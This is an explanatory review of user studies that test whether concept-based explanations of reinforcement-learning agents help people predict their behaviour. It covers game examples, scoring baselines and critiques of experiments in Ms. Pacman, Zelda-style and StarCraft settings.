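# User studies of whether concept-based explanations help people predict agent behavior

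## What is a concept-based explanation of an agent?

A concept-based explanation of an agent accounts for the agent's behavior in terms its users already understand, such as "a skull is on the left" or "holding the key". An agent is a system that takes a series of actions in an environment, such as a program that plays a video game, a robot, or the software that steers a car. Most agents in this literature are trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. This usually produces a neural network whose internal numbers can't be interpreted by the people who have to rely on it. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to make such agents understandable, and concept-based explanations are one of its methods. User studies test whether these explanations help people understand the agent and, in particular, predict what it will do.

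### The agent and its game

The old video game Montezuma's Revenge can illustrate the basic vocabulary. The player steers a small figure through an underground pyramid, and the first level has 24 rooms. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the figure must collect keys to open doors while avoiding death traps, and can pick up gems for extra score.

When a program, or agent, plays a game, the *state* is the information it has about the game at one moment, such as the image on the screen. An *action* is a single move, such as left, right or jump. After each action, the agent arrives in a new state and receives a *reward*, a number that rates the immediate result. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes learning as finding a policy that maximizes the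 total reward over time. Many agents also estimate an action value, written Q(s, a), which is the total future reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make many moves to reach the first reward. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists them: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump onto a raised platform, climb down a second ladder, walk left, jump to avoid an enemy, climb another ladder and take the golden key. The enemy is a skull that kills on contact. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a standard learning algorithm still scored zero after more than 200 million frames of play.

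Suppose a better agent has reached the floor of the room, with the skull on its left and the key beyond the skull. The agent jumps, and someone watching wants to know why.

### One jump, explained four ways

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) uses a slightly modified version of this room to introduce a method for explaining, in terms of concepts, what is wrong with a user's alternative to the agent's plan. If the user asks why the figure doesn't walk left, the explanation is that moving left fails because a skull is on the left. If the user suggests attacking the skull (a move the researchers added to the game for the example), the explanation is that an attack with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

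The method needs a classifier for each concept, which detects from the state whether the concept is present. When an action fails, the method lists every concept that is absent, including negative ones such as "no skull on the left". It then samples nearby states in which the same action works. If a listed concept is also absent from one of those states, it can't be necessary for the action, so the method removes it from the list. Any remaining concept was present in every sampled state where the action worked and is missing now, so it is the likely reason for the failure. If no concepts remain, the method reports that its vocabulary of concepts is too small.

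The viewer gets one reason in plain words, because the method deliberately names only one missing condition. The viewer can't tell from this sentence what the agent would do if the skull were three steps farther away.

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of the input that most influenced the agent's action. It is often made by blurring a small patch of the screen, measuring how much the agent's output changes, and repeating this across the whole image. For the jump, the map might show a bright spot over the skull and a fainter one around the figure. This tells the viewer which parts of the screen mattered but not how they mattered, because we would expect a bright spot over the skull whether the agent dodges skulls or chases them.

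People can misread saliency maps. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to pursue four goals in Ms. Pacman and asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal using an explanation. With saliency maps, they were right 22.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals.

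A *reward decomposition* splits the agent's expected future reward into named parts for each possible action. If the designer of the jumping agent had given it one reward for keys and another for staying alive, the action value would be a sum, Q(s, a) = Q_key(s, a) + Q_life(s, a), and the display might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Action | Key | Staying alive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
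| Jump | +70 | −10 | +60 |
| Move left | 0 | −100 | −100 |

Subtracting one row from the other gives what Saulières calls a reward difference explanation: jumping is better by 70 on keys and by 90 on survival. The viewer sees what the agent stands to gain and lose. But the table omits the skull, which is what makes moving left so dangerous, so a viewer can't work out from it how the numbers would change in another room. This kind of explanation also requires a reward that is already divided into parts. The game's own score has nothing to divide at this point, because the key brings the first points.

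A *prototype* is a stored example situation to which the agent compares the present one. Kenny et al. (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, built a network that wraps around an existing agent and bases its choices on such examples. In the original version, people choose the examples by hand. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, select them automatically from recordings of the agent's play, one for each class of action. To explain the jump, such a system would show an earlier screen in which the figure faced a skull and jumped. The example is easy to understand, but the viewer has to guess which similarity matters, because the two screens may share a skull, a ledge and a position on the floor.

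### What counts as a concept?

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a concept. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) lists definitions that include any interpretable feature that matters to a model's decision, anything that natural language can describe, a meaningful region of an image, and a predicate in formal logic.

Sreedharan and colleagues take the permissive view for agents, counting as a concept any fact that a user associates with the task's states and believes could affect an action's outcome or cost. Users can therefore supply the vocabulary themselves. The researchers let graduate students play two versions of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and then asked which features of the game seemed relevant to particular actions. Six students produced 25 distinct concepts for one version, and seven produced 38 for the other.

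Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, find this too loose and set three requirements, which they illustrate with chess:

- A concept must be grounded in human knowledge of the domain. "Higher Q-value" fails; "capturing a queen" passes.
- It must relate to the goal of the task. "Knight in A4" fails, because on its own it has no bearing on winning; "king safety" passes.
- It must apply across many situations. A full listing of the pieces on the board fails; "checkmate" passes.

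They describe the concepts of Sreedharan and colleagues, and the prototypes of Kenny et al., as merely factual statements about a state.

"Skull on the left" meets the first and third requirements. Whether it meets the second depends on how much of the explanation one counts. On its own, the phrase has no connection to the goal, like the knight in A4. The full explanation, "moving left fails because a skull is on the left", makes the connection, but only through the words around the concept. Das and colleagues put that connection inside the concept. Their concepts include "blocks an opponent win" for the board game Connect 4 and "decrease tilt" for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. These phrases describe what an action achieves in a situation, whereas "skull on the left" describes the situation before any action.

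The difference should matter for prediction. A fact about the situation can give the viewer a conditional forecast, such as "if a skull is on the left, the agent jumps." A purpose may apply to situations the viewer has never seen, since someone who knows that the agent is trying to reduce tilt can work out what it should do at a new angle. But Das and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter definition assigns no concept to some moves whose benefit comes only several steps later. Climbing down the first ladder in Montezuma's Revenge seems to be one of these moves.

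A newer criterion is based on the agent's decisions rather than the user's vocabulary. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) defines a concept as relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse states that require different actions. If g(s) is the list of yes-or-no answers that a set of concepts gives in state s, and π*(s) is the best action there, then the set must satisfy g(s) ≠ g(s′) whenever π*(s) ≠ π*(s′). The paper also shows that if the value of any action differs by at most ε between states with the same answers, an agent that decides by the concepts alone loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in expected reward, where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count.

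Raman and colleagues designed the criterion to help agents perform well, but a similar one applies to people predicting what an agent will do. If an agent acts differently in two states that its concepts describe identically, a person who has only the description can't predict both actions correctly.

The distinction between concepts and prototypes is also unclear. Vamshi and Yang treat them as separate approaches, because concept methods usually need a vocabulary or labelled data fixed in advance and don't point to concrete examples. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) notes that explanations by prototypical parts of an image can be taken as concept-based. The broad definition is workable for comparing user studies. Under it, a concept is a property of a situation that people have a word for and that a program can detect in the agent's state. Each study can then be checked for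 whether the property also relates to the goal.

### Explaining the task and explaining the agent

"Moving left fails because a skull is on the left" is a rule of the game, so it is true whoever is playing. Saulières classifies a later version of the method as one that makes the task itself readable. The original experiments support this classification, because for Sokoban, Sreedharan and colleagues produced both the plan and the rejected alternative by playing the game themselves.

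Only explanations of an action or of the policy are about the agent. An explanation of one action covers a single situation, for example that the agent jumped here because the skull was on the left, while an explanation of the policy covers many, for example that the agent jumps whenever a skull is within one step and otherwise walks towards the key. Saulières describes a method by Hayes and Shah for explaining a policy, which answers questions such as "When do you do action a?" It collects the states in which the agent takes the action, finds a short logical formula that covers them, and turns the formula into a sentence.

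A person can predict an agent's behavior from the rules of its task by also assuming that the agent is competent. Sreedharan and colleagues make this assumption when they require the agent's decision-making to be sound for its model of the task. Under this assumption, a person who knows that skulls are fatal can predict that the agent won't walk into one. But the assumption fails in the cases where a prediction is most useful. An agent that fails to detect skulls will walk into them, even though the explanation of the rule is still true.

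An explanation of an agent can also be wrong. It is *faithful* if it correctly states what produced the action. The design of some systems guarantees part of this. In the concept-based policies that Raman and colleagues study, one component turns the state into concepts and a second chooses the action from those concepts alone, so the choice is based on the stated concepts. When researchers fit an explanation to a finished agent, they have to establish faithfulness separately.

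### What the explanation is for

A person's mental model of an agent is their working beliefs about how it behaves and why. Three outcomes would show that an explanation has improved this model: the person can predict the agent's actions; they can detect flaws in the agent, such as pursuing the wrong goal or overlooking a kind of object; and their trust is calibrated, meaning they think the agent is about as reliable as it really is.

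Evidence on any of these is thin because most methods are never tested with users. Of the 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières counted, 55 included a user study. Many user studies measure something else, most often whether participants like the explanation or feel that they understand it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ratings record opinions and can't show that an explanation works for its purpose. Two studies support this objection. In the Ms. Pacman study by Towers and colleagues, people's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with how often they identified the right goal. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) tested explanations from an agent that taught people about Social Security decisions. It found only a weak correlation between satisfaction and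 test performance, and users reported being satisfied with explanations that had no practical content.

The other common substitute is how well participants perform the task themselves. Sreedharan and colleagues timed people as they solved a Sokoban puzzle, and Das and colleagues also scored users' own task performance. This measure is objective, and it is the right one if the agent's job is to teach, but it is weak evidence of whether people can predict the agent's behavior. A participant who learns from an explanation that the box won't move until the switch is on will finish the puzzle sooner, even if no agent has ever played it.

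## How can a study measure whether people predict an agent?

The most direct way to measure whether people can predict an agent is to give them a prediction task. Participants say what the agent will do, or whether it will succeed, before they see the outcome, and the researchers count how often they are right. Each task also needs a reference score for someone who knows nothing about the agent, because a score of 50% is poor if there are two possible answers and very good if there are sixteen.

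### Predicting actions

In the simplest task, participants see a situation and predict the agent's next action. Gyevnar and Towers define this formally as naming π(s), the action that the policy π selects in state s, given s and possibly an explanation. For the agent in Montezuma's Revenge, a participant would look at the figure next to the skull and answer "jump". A correct answer shows that the participant knows what the agent does in this situation, but not that they know why or what the agent is trying to achieve over the hundreds of moves that follow.

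With k possible actions, random guessing scores 1/k on average. This baseline is often too low, because agents don't use all their actions equally often. If a game has six actions but the agent shoots in six of the ten test situations, a participant who always answers "shoot" scores 60%, not 17%. Participants who assume that the agent is competent can also predict some of its actions from the rules of the game. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told participants to guess the answer of a "robot" (in fact a language model) and not to give their own, but people with no better information will probably still rely on their own judgment. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend that studies include a condition without an explanation, to measure how well people predict the agent from guesswork and common sense.

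Predicting a sequence of actions is harder, because the participant has to know how the agent weighs one consideration against another. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) had 39 people watch demonstrations of two simulated robots and then trace the path each robot would take across an unfamiliar grid. One robot was a taxi with six actions, which had to deliver a package and lost points for driving through mud. Narayan disguised the mud as yellow squares, so participants had to learn from the robot's behavior that it avoids them. Someone choosing among the six actions at random would have a 1 in 7,776 chance of matching a particular five-step path. Common sense is again a more useful comparison than random guessing, because a participant who takes the shortest route will often be right when no mud is in the way.

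Narayan scored each path in two ways. The first score counts a path as right only if it is optimal. The second, regret, is the total reward of the best path minus that of the participant's path, so a nearly optimal path has low regret. If the robot loses 3 points by crossing the mud but only 2 by going around it (two extra moves at 1 point each), a participant who predicts that the robot will cross the mud has the wrong path but a regret of only 1.

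Both scores depend on these robots always following the best path. If a defective robot took a worse path, a participant who correctly predicted it would get a high regret score. Researchers who study flawed agents have to compare the participant's path with the one the agent actually takes.

### Predicting success, goals and causes

Participants can also predict whether the agent will succeed. This tests whether they know the limits of its competence, but they can answer correctly without predicting its moves. The user study in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) used a similar format. Participants saw a map with a failed task and an explanation of the conditions the agents had violated, then answered a prediction question about a second map.

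If participants answer yes or no to whether an agent will succeed, random guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. But if the agent succeeds in eight of ten test cases, a participant who always answers "yes" scores 80% without predicting any of the failures. Averaging the accuracy on successes (100%) and on failures (0%) gives this participant a score of 50%.

When participants instead give a probability p of success, researchers can score it by the squared error (p − y)², where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Always answering 50% gives an average error of 0.25. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, always answering 80% gives 0.16, so only an error below 0.16 shows that participants can tell the agent's likely successes from its likely failures. These probabilities are also relevant to trust calibration.

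Another task is to identify the agent's goal. Researchers train several agents in the same environment, each with a different reward, and participants match an agent to one of N listed goals, so random guessing is right 1/N of the time on average. Someone who knows the goal may still get the next move wrong, because several moves can serve the same goal. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking participants for the agent's next sub-goal, such as crossing the nearest bridge, but they know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal.

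Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) used a variant of the goal task in *GANterfactual-RL*. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards and asked participants to choose, from six objects, up to two that mattered most to each agent's strategy. Participants earned a point for choosing the right object, either alone or with Pacman.

The score expected from guessing here depends on how people guess. Participants can pick one or two of the six objects in 6 + 15 = 21 ways, two of which earn the point, so choosing randomly among the 21 gives an average of 3 × 2/21 ≈ 0.29 points over the three agents. Always picking a single object other than Pacman gives an average of 3 × 1/5 = 0.6. People who saw the agents' play without explanations averaged 0.8 points out of 3, which is not much better than 0.6.

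A study can ask people to find the cause of an agent's failure, which tests whether they know what the agent relies on. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 people watched videos of agents failing to make coffee in a simulated world that the researchers had tampered with. Participants named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases for what had happened to it, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

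The 37 participants who also saw generated images of the world as the agent had expected it found the cause of the failure 64.9% of the time. The 33 who saw only the video and snapshots found it 26.5% of the time. The explanation accounts for this difference of 38 points. Comparing the first group with guessing would overstate the effect at 59 points, because people who watch a failure can work out part of the cause for themselves. This task measures diagnosis, not prediction, since participants already knew that the agent had failed.

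### Visible and withdrawn explanations

An explanation can contain the answer to the test. Participants who read "The agent jumps because a skull is on the left" can simply copy the next action. Gyevnar and Towers note that next-action tests therefore rule out explanations that name the action, and goal tests partly rule out explanations that describe the goal. A researcher could shorten the explanation to "a skull is on the left", but it would then differ from the one a user would receive.

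The user study by Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, is an extreme case of a visible explanation. Fifty participants received a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions) that imitates a Ms. Pacman agent. For each of four test questions, they also received the numbers to put into the tree, such as 15,111.683 for "Feature 12", and had to work out the tree's action. These features have no meaning in words. The researchers marked answers against the tree's action rather than the agent's, so a careful participant could score 100% without forming any belief about how the agent plays.

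Showing participants an explanation causes less trouble if it doesn't reveal the answer they have to predict. Hong and Roth showed participants the model's answer to one yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. Participants predicted first without the model's explanation of the answer they had seen, then with it. Hong and Roth measured the explanation's usefulness as accuracy with it minus accuracy without it. The explanations improved people's predictions.

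*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also left the explanation on the screen. Its 200 participants predicted whether a simulated classifier would label a curve A or B. A colored highlight marked the part of the curve that decided the label, but participants had to discover that a peak there meant A and a valley meant B. They practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Participants whose highlights were in exactly the right place averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

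To test what people have learned about the agent itself, researchers can withdraw the explanation. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, did this with a game on a 5 × 5 grid, in which the agent can move in four directions, chop down obstacles and shoot a dragon. Their protocol had two stages:

- In the training stage, participants saw ten states with the action the agent chose in each. Alongside each state they saw two counterfactuals, which are altered states in which the agent would have chopped or shot instead.
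- In the test stage, they saw ten other states without any explanation and chose the action they expected from the agent.

Participants then repeated both stages for a second agent with different priorities. The 63 people who trained with counterfactuals from the researchers' new method correctly predicted 76.2% of the actions, and the 58 who trained with counterfactuals from the method of Huber and colleagues correctly predicted 70.9%. Over 20 test states, the difference is about one answer.

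Both scores are far above the 16.7% expected from guessing among six actions, but they don't show that either kind of counterfactual helped. Every participant also saw the agent's actual choices during training and could have learned from those, and no group trained on the actual choices alone.

The same participants had to say which of the two agents would suit someone who wanted to keep costs low and which would suit someone in a hurry. They chose correctly 53.2% of the time with the new method and 58.6% with the older one, compared with 50% for guessing. Evidently, people can predict most of an agent's moves without knowing its goal. The two agents differed most clearly in whether they chopped through walls or went around them, so a participant could predict many moves correctly without noticing the difference.

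The right design depends on how people will use the explanation. For an operator who can consult a display when making a decision, a test with the explanation visible measures whether they can read it. Measuring whether the explanation has improved someone's mental model requires testing them without it. Narayan also withdrew the demonstrations at test, and repeated the test 24 to 36 hours later with the 30 participants who returned, to measure how much they had retained.

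### The case for objective measures

These tasks take more work than a questionnaire, which helps explain why so many researchers settle for ratings. Gyevnar and Towers object to relying on ratings, first because an explanation has an audience as well as a purpose. An explanation that helps a developer find a fault may do nothing to calibrate an ordinary user's trust. They propose judging explanations by their *actionability*, the ability to affect or change what people do. They add that ratings may depend on who the participants are and how researchers phrase each question, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

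Ratings are especially easy to misread when they sound like tests of prediction. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated their agreement with the statement that they felt they could anticipate the agents' next moves, and the average was 4.00 out of 5. This rating records how people felt about their ability to predict, not whether they predicted correctly. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measured performance and opinion separately. Participants first predicted an agent's choices over several episodes, then rated the explanations in a survey.

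Gyevnar and Towers would keep ratings. They accept that researchers need to know which explanations people prefer, partly because preference affects whether people adopt a system. Ratings are also more informative alongside an objective score, because together they show whether people are confident when they are right. This matters because someone with a strong false belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who received no explanation.

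They also acknowledge weaknesses in the objective tasks. The next action may be easy to guess, and it gives little information about an agent that takes thousands of actions to reach its goal. Response times are easy to record but very noisy.

Their argument doesn't show how far ratings and test scores diverge in practice, which takes an experiment that collects both.

### Identifying the goals of Ms. Pacman agents

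The Ms. Pacman study by Towers and colleagues was such an experiment. They chose to ask about goals because most earlier tests had asked about the next action, while reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its reward over a whole game. The four goals differed in what earned or cost the agent points:

- Eat dots: 1 point for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: 1 point for each energy pill and for each ghost eaten while it is blue.
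- Survive: half a point for every time step alive.
- Lose a life: minus half a point for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

Each of the 100 participants answered 16 questions in random order, four for each of four types of explanation, none of which was concept-based. Each question showed a game situation with an explanation of the agent's decision.

The most successful explanation was a video of how the agent had continued from a similar situation during training, with an average accuracy of 53.0%. Accuracy was 34.9% with a text and chart summary of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps, and 28.7% with a sentence naming the agent's next action. Only the saliency map, at 22.5%, fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

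Whether these scores differ from guessing depends on the number of answers, which was 400 for each type. If every answer were a guess, the number correct would average 400 × 0.25 = 100, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 8.7, and would fall between 83 and 117 about 95% of the time. The counts were 213 for the video, 140 for the reward summary, 115 for the named action and 91 for the saliency map. (Dividing them by 400 gives percentages up to a quarter of a point above the published averages.) Only the counts for the video and the reward summary fall outside the range.

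This calculation treats the 400 answers as independent, although each person gave four of them. In the worst case, each person would get all four right or all four wrong, which would double the standard deviation and widen the range to 66–134. The results for the video and the reward summary would still fall outside it.

The 34.9% accuracy for the reward summary is still misleading, because much of it comes from one goal. Each goal accounts for 100 of the 400 answers, and participants were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that tried to lose a life. That goal produced about 50 of the 140 correct answers, and about 25 of the 40 correct answers beyond the 100 expected from guessing.

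The other three goals account for the remaining 90 correct answers out of 300, or 30%. Guessing 300 times would produce about 60 to 90 correct answers 95% of the time, so this result is at the very edge of that range. Towers and colleagues explain the exception by noting that losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could identify it by the minus sign. The summary helped people recognize that agent but did little to help them distinguish the other three.

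Results for the sentence naming the next action show a similar imbalance. Participants identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time and agents with other goals about 23% of the time. They also chose "survive" more often than any other answer, 144 times out of 400, compared with 59 for "eat energy pills and ghosts". Part of their success with the surviving agent therefore came from favoring that answer whichever agent they saw.

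The video was the only explanation with a clear advantage for every goal, with accuracy ranging from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating energy pills and ghosts. With the video, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four answers right. About 5 would do so by guessing, and between 5 and 9 did so with each of the other explanations.

Towers and colleagues had no group without an explanation. The sentence naming the next action can serve as a baseline instead, since Gyevnar and Towers suggest using this kind of description as one in some cases. Compared with that baseline, the video added about 24 points. Unlike the other explanations, the video shows the agent playing, so anyone testing a concept-based explanation might want to compare it with letting people watch the agent for the same length of time.

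### Confidence, self-rated understanding and accuracy

Participants in the Ms. Pacman study rated their confidence after each answer. After each type of explanation, they also rated how well it had helped them understand the agent's goal. The table counts an answer as confident if the participant marked it "confident" or "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct answers (of 400) | Confident answers (of 400) | Accuracy of confident answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
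|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar play | 213 | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Summary of expected rewards | 140 | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Named next action | 115 | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 91 | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

Participants felt they understood the agent's goal almost as well from the named action as from the video, but they identified it about half as often from the named action. They rated the reward summary lowest for understanding, although it was second in accuracy. A researcher who collected only the ratings would have ranked the saliency map above the reward summary.

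Confidence was a useful signal of accuracy only for the video, where 31% of "unconfident" answers and 60% of "very confident" ones were right. For the named action, only 21% of "very confident" answers were right, a lower share than for "unconfident" ones. With the saliency map, nearly half of all answers were confident, but these were no more accurate than guesses.

In two other experiments, people's opinions of explanations also did not match how much the explanations helped them. Huber and colleagues' counterfactuals raised the average score on the Pacman strategy task from 0.8 to 1.65 out of 3, but the people who received them were no more satisfied than those who received none. In *HiBRIDGE* (2026), 20 participants compared two styles of explanation for a robot that takes part in group conversations. They chose the hierarchical style in 45 of 80 judgments, but neither style improved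 their predictions of the robot's behavior.

Ratings and performance sometimes agree. In the coffee experiment, participants who received explanations found more causes and also reported higher satisfaction and trust. In a study by Baer and colleagues, however, ratings were least informative about performance when the explanations failed. Different groups saw highlights that overlapped the decisive part of the curve by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. With complete overlap, ratings correlated weakly to moderately with prediction accuracy (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question). With less overlap, the correlation mostly fell towards zero. At 70% and 55% overlap, average accuracy was only 54% and 53%, close to guessing, but 40% and 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

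Baer and colleagues also found that people can predict an AI's labels well without correctly describing the pattern it used. Of the 23 participants who had complete overlap and predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels correctly, 12 described the right pattern when asked, 9 described a wrong one and 2 described none. Some of the other 11 may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, since an abstract curve is hard to describe. Others may have learned to use the highlights without learning what the classifier was doing.

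## Do concept explanations help people forecast what an agent will do next?

Concept explanations helped people forecast what an agent would do next in the few experiments that tested this directly, although the agents were simple and the gains were mostly modest. People who had read why an agent trains soldiers, or which objects it avoids, later predicted more of its moves correctly than people who had only watched it. Researchers also cite other experiments for this conclusion, but those asked participants what an agent can do, what an on-screen explanation implies, or what number a formula produces, rather than what an agent would do next.

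### What an agent can do and what it will do

In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021), Verma, Marpally and Srivastava developed a way to describe an agent's abilities in its user's words. They tested the descriptions with a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the hero, Link, must defeat the monster Ganon, pick up a key and escape through a door. The agent controls Link with five keyboard keys, four for turning and moving and one for everything else.

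The method first gives the agent random tasks and records the states it passes through. It then translates these states into the user's vocabulary, which for this game has seven terms, including "has the key", "next to" and "alive". Each change from one description to another suggests a capability. The method works out the conditions for each capability by giving the agent more tasks. For example, to test whether Ganon has to be alive for the "defeat Ganon" capability, it can check which states the agent can reach from a state where Ganon is alive.

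The result was six capabilities: go next to Ganon, go next to the key, go next to the door, defeat Ganon, pick up the key and open the door. Each comes with its conditions and effects. For example, to defeat Ganon, Link must be in a neighboring cell while Ganon is alive, and afterwards Ganon's cell is empty.

These descriptions fit the definition of a concept well, and they connect properties such as "has the key" to winning the game.

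Verma and colleagues recruited 108 people online and split them into two groups of 54. Everyone read the rules of the game, then one group read the six capabilities and the other read what each of the five keys does. Both groups chose a short phrase to summarize each description, and most people in the capability group chose correctly. The hardest description was "pick up the key", which 16% mistook for "break the key".

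For each of five questions, everyone then saw two pictures of the game and chose which of five sequences Link could take to get from the first to the second. After quality checks, 43 people remained in the capability group and 41 in the key group. The capability group was significantly faster on all five questions. It also gave more correct answers, but the paper shows accuracy only in a chart and reports significance tests only for time.

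Verma and colleagues conclude that capabilities make it easier to analyze and predict the agent's behavior. But the capability group chose between sequences of capabilities, such as going to the key and picking it up, while the keypress group chose between strings of more than a dozen keypresses. To check a string, they had to trace Link's path across the grid and remember that pressing a key for a new direction only turns him. Checking keypresses would take longer even for someone who understood the agent perfectly.

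The capability options may also have been easier to rule out. Anyone who has read the rules can reject a sequence in which Link opens the door before he has the key, without knowing anything about the agent. The two groups' questions could therefore differ in difficulty even though guessing would be right 20% of the time in both. A fairer test would give both groups the same options, for example five pictures of possible end states.

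Even with identical options, the question would be about what Link *can* do. Suppose one agent always fights Ganon first and another always fetches the key first. Both have the same six capabilities, so the correct test answers would be the same for both, even though their next moves differ. The experiment shows that people reason more easily about a plan described in large steps than in small ones, but not that they could forecast which plan the agent would follow.

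### Variables and purposes

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports a study that asked people what the agent would do next. The agent played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a player builds a base and trains marines (soldiers) to destroy an enemy. It had four actions, and nine variables described its situation, including the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and allied units.

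The explanations come from a graph of causes and effects. The researchers draw the arrows by hand and label each with an action. For example, training marines increases the number of allied units by an amount that depends on the supply depots and barracks. While the agent learns to play, a regression estimates the size of each effect. To explain an action, the method follows the arrows from the variable that the action changes to the variables that earn reward, then leaves out most of the steps in between.

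If a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks, the method answers that more depots would serve the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. It finds this answer by comparing the current number of depots (one) with the number at which building a barracks would be the better choice (three), but the answer doesn't include either number.

Each of the 120 participants saw one of four kinds of explanation. They watched five clips of the agent playing, and everyone except the group that saw only clips could ask why it did or didn't take an action. They then watched eight new clips without explanations and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0.

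| What participants saw with the first clips | Average score (of 16) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal explanation | 10.90 | 68% |
| Causal explanation with more detailed actions | 10.20 | 63% |
| The variable that the action affects | 8.97 | 56% |
| No explanation | 8.53 | 53% |

The bottom two groups scored close to 8, which is what someone would get by always answering "I don't know", but participants hardly ever chose that answer. When Madumal and colleagues gave it no points, the averages barely changed. The percentages in the table come from that second calculation. People who only watched the clips were right about half the time, and causal explanations added about 1.2 correct predictions out of eight.

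The causal explanation had a statistically significant advantage over both no explanation (p = 0.006) and the explanation that named only a variable (p = 0.034). The more detailed version did not differ significantly from any other condition.

The explanation that named a variable took the form "this action is likely to increase the number of supply depots". It used human terms and so met the broad definition of a concept, but it improved on watching the clips by only three percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. The causal explanation also included what the depots were for. This contrast supports Das and colleagues' requirement that a concept should relate to the goal of the task.

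The purpose may not be the only reason for the difference, because causal explanations were also longer and could contrast the agent's action with an alternative. But reading more doesn't seem to have been enough to raise scores, since people in the causal group who asked more questions did not score higher.

In four of the eight test clips, the agent's behavior followed a chain of causes that participants had already seen, but with different numbers. The other four required them to combine chains from different clips. Participants did slightly worse on these, which suggests that they could partly apply what the explanations taught them to new situations.

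### What an action makes possible

The follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), began with a study of people's own explanations. Thirty participants watched the StarCraft agent and wrote 240 explanations of its behavior. The explanations most often referred to a future action that depended on the present one, for example that the agent was training marines in order to attack.

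The researchers added such future actions, which they call distal, to the causal explanations. They also fitted a small decision tree to the agent's behavior to find the values at which its choice would change. If the agent trains marines and a user asks why it isn't building barracks, the new explanation is that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units and is training marines so that it can attack. The goal is still to destroy enemy units and buildings.

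Ninety people then took part in three scenarios, one with no explanations, one with causal explanations and one with distal explanations. In each scenario, after any explanations, they watched four new clips and chose one of three actions or "I don't know" for each clip. Each percentage in the table is based on 120 answers, four from each of 30 people.

| Scenario | Question | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
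|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy an enemy base | What will the agent do next? | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | What will the agent do next? | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build together with the agent | What would you do next? | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations beat no explanation in all three scenarios. Their largest lead over causal explanations, 81% against 50%, came in the building scenario, where participants said what they themselves would do. That is a useful test of cooperation, but not of forecasting the agent's behavior. In the two scenarios where participants did forecast the agent's behavior, distal explanations led causal ones by 7 and 9 points, and neither difference was statistically significant.

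In the follow-up, causal explanations improved forecasts by 15 points in the battle for the enemy base and by 9 in the rescue. The gain in the battle is significant if all answers count as independent (p = 0.019), but not quite significant if people's total scores are compared (p = 0.056). The gain in the rescue is not significant by either test. Causal explanations also improved forecasts in the first experiment, so they probably help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

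Distal explanations state both the action that comes later and the number at which the agent will change its behavior, and either could help someone predict. A person who reads "fewer than the optimal 18" can expect marines at 10 units and something else at 20. Participants received both pieces of information together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Common sense also helped people predict the agent's actions. In the rescue, people with no explanation were right 62% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three actions. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have known what to expect in a rescue or a battle.

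Both methods also require someone to draw a graph correctly, which was feasible in this game. When the researchers used the causal model to predict the StarCraft agent's actions by computer, it was right up to 94.7% of the time, and the decision tree was right 97.4% of the time, which suggests that the explanations described the agent fairly accurately. Drawing the graph would be much harder in a task with hundreds of variables.

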